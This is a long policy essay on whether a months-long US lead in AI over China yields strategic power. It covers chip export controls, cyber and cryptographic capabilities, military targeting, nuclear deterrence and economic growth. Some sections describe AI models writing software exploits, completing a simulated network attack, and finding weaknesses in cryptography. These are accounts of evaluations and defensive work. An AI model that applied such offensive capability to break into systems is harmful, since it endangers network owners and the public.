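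China's chipmakers have two main problems that money alone hasn't solved. They can't buy extreme ultraviolet lithography machines, which print the finest circuits and which only the Dutch company ASML makes. They also can't yet make large quantities of high-bandwidth memory, which feeds data to an AI chip quickly enough to keep it busy.

China's advantage is in electricity. IFP reports that China generated more than twice as much as the United States in 2025, after the two were level in 2010. China also added more than 430 gigawatts of wind and solar capacity in 2025. If those plants ran at a fifth of capacity on average, they would supply 86 gigawatts, enough for about 60 million chips at 1.4 kilowatts each, including cooling. Most of this electricity will go to other uses, but China will run short of advanced chips long before it runs short of power for them.

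Plentiful electricity helps China use worse chips. If a Chinese chip needs three times as much electricity as an American one for the same calculation, China can use its spare power to run it anyway. But spare power doesn't help China make enough chips.

The United States could have more chips than it can power. Data centres used 4–5% of its electricity in 2024 and could use 9–17% by 2030, according to projections that IFP cites. New transmission projects take about ten years on average to plan, permit and build. In a Gallup poll, a large majority of Americans opposed an AI data centre in their area, and New York has paused permits for the largest new ones. If American companies bought chips faster than they could connect them to the grid, some of the chips would sit unused in warehouses, and the country would benefit less from its lead in chip production.

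### Whether the controls backfire

*Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) argues that chip controls have not protected lasting advantages. It cites a study of thirty semiconductor companies that found no evidence that export controls reduced innovation at the affected firms, which spent more on research and filed more patents. Hardware shortages also led Chinese developers to use efficient methods. DeepSeek, for example, used H800 chips, which Nvidia had slowed to comply with an early version of the rules.

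Kimi K3 gives some recent support to the argument that efficiency can make up for limited hardware. Moonshot built a strong model with comparatively little computing power, according to Yu (2026) in *Chinese AI startup Moonshot dispute puts US-China AI cooperation at risk*. Some researchers credited the company's own technical innovations, as Shen (2026) reported in *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3*. But if Moonshot did use large numbers of rented Blackwell chips, Kimi K3 is weaker evidence for the argument.

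The study of chip companies is weaker evidence than it may seem, because research spending and patents measure a company's effort rather than the quantity or quality of its chips. A firm that loses its foreign suppliers has to spend more on research to replace what it used to buy, and it may still make fewer or worse chips than it would have without the controls.

Anthropic replies that Beijing began its big chip programmes years before the controls, so it would be trying to replace American chips anyway. China has itself restricted imports of some Nvidia chips. Ferreira (2026), in *China's Moonshot AI reportedly used Nvidia Blackwell chips for training Kimi K3*, reports that Moonshot got around Chinese import controls as well as American export controls. Selling China more chips would therefore not necessarily make it stop developing its own.

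Anthropic answers that laboratories need compute to discover efficient methods, and that executives at leading Chinese laboratories name the shortage of chips as a chief constraint. Their agreement is notable, although both have a reason to stress how much chips matter. Anthropic would benefit from tighter controls, and the Chinese executives would benefit from looser ones. A leader can also copy any efficient method that its rivals publish.

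Michael Horowitz, also writing in McGuire and colleagues' collection, considers it an open question whether American chip sales will help China compete at the frontier or weaken its incentive to invest in its own companies, but he would bet that they help China compete.

Much of the disagreement is about timing. Export controls could deprive China of a great deal of computing power over the next three years but leave it with a stronger chip industry in ten years. If AI research becomes fully automated by 2028, as OpenAI and Anthropic expect, the shortage would matter most, because China would be short of chips just as AI running on them began to do the work of researchers. If full automation takes until the late 2030s, the United States might have given up sales and influence and still face a rival with plenty of its own chips.

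### What American rules cover

The United States began restricting exports of advanced chips and chipmaking machines to China in October 2022. In January 2026 the House of Representatives voted 369–22 to extend export law to remote access, but the Senate had not passed the bill when Anthropic wrote about it in May. A government memo that month reaffirmed the ban on selling Blackwell chips to Chinese companies.

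IFP supports three other bills, none of which had become law when it published its recommendations:

- The AI OVERWATCH Act would write the ban on exporting the most advanced chips to China into law, so that a president could not lift it alone.
- The Chip Security Act would require chips to confirm their location, which would make smuggling easier to detect.
- The MATCH Act would extend controls to all of China for immersion deep-ultraviolet machines, the older kind of lithography equipment that Chinese factories still rely on. IFP reported that Congress planned to include it in the annual defence bill.

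Estimates of what tighter rules would achieve differ widely. IFP thinks they could raise the American advantage in usable computing power from tenfold to well over a hundredfold. A study that Anthropic cites puts the advantage at about elevenfold if the United States strengthens its restrictions on China's access to American compute. IFP's estimate also assumes tighter controls on chipmaking machines, but that may not explain the whole difference.

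Even IFP expects the larger chip advantage to add only several months to the American lead in models. Under the formula, a rival with fully automated research and a hundredth of the leader's chips would make hardly any progress. Both predictions could be right if Chinese laboratories keep learning most of what they need from abroad, or if people continue to do much of the research.

The US government has also begun to apply export controls to AI models. A January 2025 framework put the weights of the most advanced closed models under export control for the first time and sorted countries into three tiers, according to *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026). The government later rescinded the framework but kept the legal powers behind it. A subsequent letter required a licence to transfer Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models to any foreign person, including people in allied countries.

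### Countries that make, host and rent the chips

No country makes advanced AI chips alone. American companies design most of them, TSMC manufactures many of them in Taiwan, South Korean companies make much of the memory, and Dutch and Japanese companies supply essential machines. American export controls work only while the other countries cooperate. They cooperate because they share American concerns about China and value their alliances with the United States, according to *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025). The MATCH Act would test that cooperation by having the United States act alone if negotiations with allies failed.

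Supplying a key part of chip production lets a country hold others back, but it doesn't give that country automated research of its own. The Netherlands, for example, could stop almost anyone from building an advanced chip factory, but it has no frontier AI lab.

A state gains even less from hosting chips. If Moonshot did train Kimi K3 in Thailand, a Thai data centre earned rent and Moonshot got the model. Hosts have some influence, because they can close a data centre or let inspectors in. IFP notes that American and Chinese developers use large amounts of computing power in third countries, so an agreement to limit automated research would need the hosts' help.

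Most other countries rent computing power from American companies, and many now want more of their own. In the Chatham House paper *How a surge in defence and dual-use technology investment*, Bego (2026) expects defence spending and fear of dependence to produce more national AI industries, and identifies investment and access to the latest infrastructure as the main barriers. If investors lost confidence in expensive frontier models, Bego thinks, attention could move to cheaper open ones, and smaller countries could compete on how well they use AI. That would help them less in a contest over automated research, because whoever had the most chips would still run the most agents.

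Automation could help a rich country with few AI researchers, such as the United Arab Emirates or Saudi Arabia. A one-gigawatt site with about 700,000 chips would have roughly 40% of OpenAI's estimated computing power if the chips were as fast as Nvidia's H100. If its model and methods were as good as OpenAI's, the formula would put such a country at about 40% of OpenAI's pace, without the decades it takes to train a generation of scientists. But it would need American permission to buy the chips, and probably to use the best research model. If an open-weight model could do the research, the country would need permission only for the chips.

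## Whether a lead in AI becomes military or economic power

A US lead of about eight months over China in AI would matter only if Washington could use it before China caught up. A government that needs one month to put a new model to use then has seven months before its rival gets a similar one. If it needs three years, the rival will catch up long before the government benefits from the model. The time needed depends on what has to change besides the software. A hacking program works as soon as somebody runs it, but new weapons need factories, and economic change requires many separate workplaces to change how they operate.

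### Breaking into a rival's computers

To break into a computer, an attacker has to find a flaw in its software and then write an exploit, a program that uses the flaw to do something the owner never allowed. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes Anthropic's tests of its model on both tasks. The earlier Claude Opus 4.6 turned flaws in the Firefox browser into working exploits only twice in several hundred attempts, while Mythos Preview did so 181 times. Anthropic engineers with no security training asked Mythos Preview one evening for a way to take over a computer remotely, and had a working exploit the next morning.

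Anthropic had not trained the model for this skill, which came from general improvements in coding, reasoning and working alone. Automated AI research is meant to produce the same improvements, so a country that sped up its AI research could acquire a new weapon without intending to.

The AI Security Institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* describes an outside test of the model in a simulated attack on a company's network. The attack has 32 steps and would take a person about 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to finish it, succeeding in three of ten attempts. But nobody was defending the network, and the test didn't penalize the model for setting off alarms, so the institute couldn't say whether it would succeed against a well-defended target. Many of the targets a government would most want to attack in a war are well defended.

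Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) reviewed the public evidence on finding flaws and writing exploits separately. Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025 at writing exploits, with a 90% interval of 3 to 13 months. Its advantage at finding flaws was less clear. In May, 21 notable organisations recorded 262% more serious flaws than their 2025 baseline, but Anthropic had offered its partners up to $100 million of free use, so the increase may reflect more searching rather than a more capable model. Mythos Preview found one minor flaw in curl, a heavily audited program that other AI tools had already checked.

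A jump seven months ahead of the trend could mean a longer lead over a rival such as China. If the rival was eight months behind and stayed on the old trend, it would need 15 months to match the jump. A state's lead in one dangerous skill can also be much longer than its average lead. *AI and International Security* (Pruet, Makanju and colleagues, 2026), an OpenAI paper based on interviews with American security officials and experts, uses the term "spiky AI" for systems with extraordinary abilities in narrow areas, such as cybersecurity.

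Anthropic used its head start for defence by giving the model to selected organisations under Project Glasswing. Anthropic says the model found thousands of previously unknown flaws, including some in every major operating system and browser. Firefox's developers fixed more security bugs in April than in all of 2025. Anthropic argues that if a Chinese laboratory had built such a model first, the Communist Party could have used it to get further into critical American infrastructure. That is plausible, though Anthropic makes the argument in a paper where it calls for tighter controls on its Chinese competitors.

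A government with the first such model has to choose between exploiting the flaws it finds and fixing them, because a fix for Linux or Firefox protects Chinese users as well as American ones. Flaws that it keeps secret also lose their value as other people find them. If defenders fix 10% of the remaining flaws each month, 43% will still be usable after eight months, compared with 6% if they fix 30% a month. The access an attacker has already gained can outlast the lead, since an intruder who gets into a network in the second month can steal its files and leave other ways back in.

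Carlini and colleagues expect AI to help defenders more than attackers in the long run, but think attackers could benefit first. By late August, OpenAI, Anthropic and more than 100 other companies were warning that organisations had only months to prepare for AI-enabled attacks (Axios, *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning*, 2026). A few days later, OpenAI said its Astra model had reached a "critical" level of hacking ability and that it would initially limit the model's most powerful functions to trusted testers (Axios, *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs*, 2026). Anthropic's lead over OpenAI, its main American competitor, therefore lasted less than five months.

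### Weaknesses in cryptography

A flaw in the mathematics of a widely used encryption method can expose everything that relies on it, not just the computers running one program. *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (Anthropic, 2026) describes how the company's researchers used Mythos Preview in July 2026 to find better attacks on HAWK, a proposed digital signature method, and on a simplified version of AES, a widely used cipher. Neither attack affected any system in use.

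That had changed by 5 December, when Anthropic and OpenAI announced that, while testing unreleased models, each had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They had told the US government first, and withheld their methods and the names of the affected algorithms. They said the weaknesses were not an immediate threat to the public and did not affect the American post-quantum standards, which use different mathematics. Both companies now plan to finish moving their systems to those standards in the first half of 2027, several years earlier than they had intended.

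Three days before, the National Security Agency (NSA) and two other US agencies had said the discoveries "do not present an immediate and widespread threat" (Matishak and Martin, *Feds*, 2026). On the same day, the NSA urged operators of the most sensitive government networks to "immediately accelerate" their move to the new standards. Both statements can be true because replacing encryption takes a long time and the NSA says adversaries already collect encrypted information to decrypt later. *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory* (Tsai, 2026) quotes the agency's warning at length.

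Britain's National Cyber Security Centre confirmed that the discovery was new and valid, and that it concerned algorithms now in use. Its chief technology officer, Ollie Whitehouse, said the centre had learned of the discovery from the United States through classified channels (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research*). So two companies told their own government, which told a close ally, while other countries got a public warning without the details.

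An intelligence agency could gain a lot from breaking another state's encryption. Suppose a foreign ministry's messages must stay secret for ten years, and the ministry needs one more year to replace its encryption. Another state that records the messages and learns to break the old encryption within eleven years will still find secrets in them. The first state to break the encryption can also read current messages while its rival still trusts the encryption. To keep its own secrets, it has to replace its own encryption before the rival makes the same discovery. Judging by Anthropic's and OpenAI's plans, eight months may be about long enough for a technology company to replace its encryption, but an army with old radios and satellites will probably take much longer.

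A lead of this kind is also easy to lose. Two laboratories found weaknesses separately, and if these were the same weaknesses, a third laboratory with equally good models could probably find them too. Pruet and colleagues give the example of public-key cryptography, which British intelligence invented and kept secret for years, until researchers elsewhere described it openly. By warning the public, the US government has also told its rivals that there are weaknesses to find.

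The US government is now trying to control the research. Soghoian (2026), in *Silence at NIST, Panic on X*, cites a Reuters report that the NSA has made the laboratories stop their AI research on cryptography and has proposed rules for future work. He thinks this is unwise and won't succeed. The restrictions could stop American laboratories from leaking dangerous methods, but they would not slow a Chinese laboratory's search for them.

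These findings are the best public evidence that a lead in AI can give a government something of strategic value within months. The size of the gain is unknown, because nobody outside the companies and a few governments can tell how practical the attacks are. Matthew Prince, who runs the internet company Cloudflare and received a briefing, told people to assume that the attacks affect anything using RSA or elliptic-curve cryptography, two of the most common kinds. However, the news site Bloomingbit says the Financial Times reported that the research did not break RSA-2048, a standard used in online finance.

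### What AI changed in the war on Iran

Anthropic says in *2028* that a regime with a new AI ability in targeting, finding software flaws or coordinating drone swarms can deploy it in "weeks, not years". This is believable for finding software flaws. The most informative recent case for targeting is the American military's Maven system, which began in 2017 as a way to analyse drone video.

Maven, which the data company Palantir supplies, helped strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the US-Israeli war on Iran, which began on 28 February 2026. One strike killed about 120 children at a school in Minab. According to Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026), press reports citing US officials blamed outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and too much reliance on AI. The Pentagon had not released its findings by 26 November. Palantir says there is no evidence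 that its software was at fault.

Maven reportedly used Anthropic's Claude at the time. Dario Amodei said in June that a person makes the final decision and that he did not know what part, if any, Claude had played in the strike, The Next Web reported. Nobody has published a comparison of Maven with and without its newest model, so it is impossible to tell from public information how much of the speed came from recent advances in AI.

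The case supports part of Anthropic's claim. Once an armed force has a system like Maven, with its data feeds, trained staff and legal approvals, it may be able to install a better model in weeks. But Maven was almost nine years old when the war began. A rival with an equally good model but no such system would have needed much longer to get the same use out of the model.

Faster targeting also makes other weaknesses matter more. If 1% of the entries in a target list are out of date, a force that strikes 100 targets a day will hit about one wrong place a day, and a force that strikes 1,000 will hit about ten. Checking each of the 1,000 targets for half an hour would take 500 hours of work a day, or about 60 analysts on eight-hour shifts. A better model might do some of the checking, but it couldn't detect that a building had become a school without a recent picture or record. The force would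 also need at least 1,000 bombs or missiles a day, which a better model wouldn't supply.

Former US Navy secretary Richard Danzig told Pruet and colleagues that AI's effect on the military depends mainly on how well the military absorbs it. He compared a force that can't absorb AI to someone at a feast with their jaw wired shut. In Kreps and colleagues' collection, political scientist James Fearon makes a similar point about new weapons. An AI system might design a brilliant drone swarm, but people would still have to build the factories, agree on thousands of details and train the troops. He thinks the biggest military gains may go to whichever country uses AI to make its arms industry far more productive, which would take longer than eight months.

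Pruet and colleagues describe one way a small advantage could have a sudden effect. In their thought experiment, a plan looks attractive at first but leaves an army without fuel after the tenth decision. Staff whose AI can reliably look only nine decisions ahead will accept the plan, but looking one decision further would lead them to avoid it. A side with slightly better planning software could then set traps that its opponent can't see. A short lead might therefore matter in war, though real planners also have to cope with bad information and luck.

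A short lead would be most useful to a state that could choose when to fight and had a limited aim. Fearon thinks better targeting could help China disable American forces in the western Pacific at the start of an attack on Taiwan. American bases there are already vulnerable to Chinese missiles, so a modest improvement in targeting might matter. In general, though, he expects AI to favour defenders, because attackers have to cross open ground where better sensors and weapons can find and hit them. The war on Iran provides little evidence about this, since Iran was much weaker than either the United States or China.

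### Whether AI could undo nuclear deterrence

Nuclear weapons limit what any of these advantages can achieve. North Korea has a tiny economy and less than half of South Korea's population, but its nuclear weapons make it too dangerous to invade. Fearon argues that a country with far better AI would face the same problem against any nuclear-armed state. To escape it, the country would need either a first strike that destroyed all of its rival's nuclear weapons or a nearly perfect defence against any that survived.

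A first strike has to destroy almost all of a rival's launchers at once. Suppose the rival has 100 hidden launchers and AI raises the chance of destroying each one to 99%. If the attacks are independent, the chance of destroying them all is only about 37%. Raising that chance to 95% would require each attack to succeed 99.95% of the time. The attacker could never rehearse the whole operation against the real target, and the rival could add decoys or move its launchers at random. Fearon therefore doubts that even a superintelligent system could give a leader much confidence that the strike would work.

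An attacker might avoid this arithmetic by disabling the rival's command system, which could stop every weapon at once. Fearon replies that states can disconnect these systems from outside networks and protect the remaining radio links with strong encryption and printed tables of random codes. The December findings weaken his point about encryption, because some encryption that looked strong in 2025 may no longer be. Random codes that each side uses only once would not depend on the mathematics behind that encryption. A cyberattack would also probably disable the weapons only temporarily, so the attacker would still have to destroy them or overthrow the government.

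Missile defence has similar problems. Even if AI could design a shield that stopped every missile, a rival could deliver nuclear weapons in other ways. Russia has been developing Poseidon, a long-range nuclear-powered torpedo, partly because it worries about American missile defences. A desperate state might even smuggle a bomb into its rival's territory before a war.

Submarines are the hardest weapons to find. Pruet and colleagues ask what would happen if AI sped up progress in undersea sensing tenfold from 2030. By 2040 the field would have made progress that would have taken a century at the old rate. The last of America's twelve planned Columbia-class submarines would not yet have gone on its first deployment, but sensing technology would already be 50 years ahead of what planners had expected it to face at the end of its service.

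That would be a serious problem for every state with nuclear submarines, but it doesn't show that a short lead would be decisive. If research moved at ten times the old pace, an eight-month lead would equal less than seven years of progress in sensing at the old pace. The leader would then have to build the sensors and place them across an ocean, which might take longer than the rival needed to make the same discoveries. The rival could also take precautions as soon as it saw the danger. Fearon mentions a suggestion that the United States, Russia and China could move missile submarines into large lakes, such as Superior, Baikal and Qinghai, where enemy ships can't follow.

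The contributors to the collection disagree partly because they answer different questions. Fearon asks whether a disarming strike would work, while Mueller's warning about preventive attacks concerns what leaders believe, so Fearon's argument reassures only leaders who accept it. Brundage shares Mueller's worry and writes that a threatened government may feel an "imperative to strike first".

They also differ over how much time a threatened state would have. Most of the countermeasures Fearon describes, such as adding decoys or rebuilding communications, depend on the state seeing the threat coming. If AI went from useless to extremely dangerous in a few months, some of them would come too late. Fearon accepts that countermeasures can be slow and risky, but points out that states can start on them now. He also objects to arguments that assume AI could have any ability that physics permits.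 If a system could control the minds of a country's leaders, for example, no precaution would help, and the country might have more serious problems than threats to its nuclear weapons.

Fearon's case seems stronger on the narrow question. The evidence from Mythos Preview and cryptography makes it easier to imagine AI damaging part of a nuclear force, but a country attempting a disarming strike must be nearly certain of disabling all of it. The attacker would be risking its own cities on a lead it might have measured wrongly. This undercuts Aschenbrenner's claim that a lead of "mere months" could be enough, at least against a country that has carefully protected its weapons.

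### How much richer a lead could make a country

A state could also become dominant by growing faster than its rivals. If its economy grows by 10% a year and a rival's grows by 3%, its size relative to the rival doubles in about 10.5 years. If it grows by 30% a year instead, doubling takes about three years. Either growth rate would have to last far longer than eight months. If the rival began growing just as fast after eight months, the leader's relative size would have increased by only 4.5% with 10% annual growth, or 17% with 30%.

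The gain would be larger if growth kept speeding up. Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025) argues that one country might then come to produce most of the world's output without attacking anyone. In a simple example, two economies start at the same size, and AI makes the first one's output double in 24 months, then in 12, then in 6, then in 3. The second follows the same path eight months later.

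| Months since the leader's growth took off | Leader's output | Follower's output | Leader's output as a multiple of the follower's |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24 | 2 | 1.6 | 1.3 |
| 36 | 4 | 2.5 | 1.6 |
| 42 | 8 | 3.6 | 2.2 |
| 45 | 16 | 4.5 | 3.6 |

As with a lead in capability, the follower stays eight months behind, but the same lag gives the leader a growing advantage. This depends on AI doing physical work as well as research, since an economy can't double in three months unless mines, power stations and factories expand about that quickly. It also assumes that the follower gets nothing from the leader before the eight months are up, although companies normally want to sell their best products abroad. Growth would eventually reach some limit, and the follower could then begin to catch up.

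Even a much richer country could not safely conquer a nuclear-armed rival. But it could spend far more than its rival on weapons, offer other countries better terms, and buy up scarce materials. Economic dominance could bring a great deal of influence without the power to dictate to every other country.

So far AI's measured effect on output is small. The economist Jason Furman estimated in *The AI Boom's Two Engines* (2026) that building data centres had raised American output by about 0.3%, or about 0.6% including the effect of the accompanying stock market boom. An economy growing at 3% a year adds 0.6% in about ten weeks. Most of the increase came from spending on AI rather than from using it, and Furman calls the signs of higher productivity "debatable and not large".

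Output could still rise quickly later. Pruet and colleagues cite an economic model from Epoch AI in which AI doubles the world's productivity in three years, or 26% growth a year, if full automation needs only 2,500 times as much training compute as the largest model had used. The result depends on that assumption. It also covers the whole world, so it doesn't show that one country would keep the gains.

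### What would show that a few months are enough

Governments could test part of this without a war. In an exercise, one team could attack a set of well-defended networks with the newest model, while a second team attacked identical networks with the best model from eight months earlier. Both teams would have the same chips and the same amount of time, and the defenders would start with the older model. The organisers would then give the defenders the newest model and let them try to remove the intruders. If the first team had taken over most of its networks, the second had taken over few, and the defenders still couldn't get the intruders out, an eight-month lead would be enough for a lasting gain in cyber power. If the defenders recovered within a few weeks, the attackers would have gained only what they could steal or break in the meantime.

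For armed forces, the most useful figure would be the time between a laboratory's first use of a model and a military unit's first use of it to do something the unit could not do before. Pruet and colleagues suggest measuring a related delay, between a government's decision to use the country's computing power for a national purpose and that power becoming available. A six-month delay of either kind would use up three-quarters of an eight-month lead before the lead had any effect. A delay of a few weeks would support Anthropic's claim, but only if the unit then did much better in exercises against an opponent with the older model.

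The economic evidence for Forethought's argument would be a gap in growth that appeared after one country got a new generation of AI and remained after others got it too, provided they had as many chips and were putting them to use as quickly. If the leader's output rose by an extra 17% in eight months, ordinary economic statistics would show it. If the follower then grew just as fast with the same AI, the leader would keep that 17%, but its lead would stop growing.
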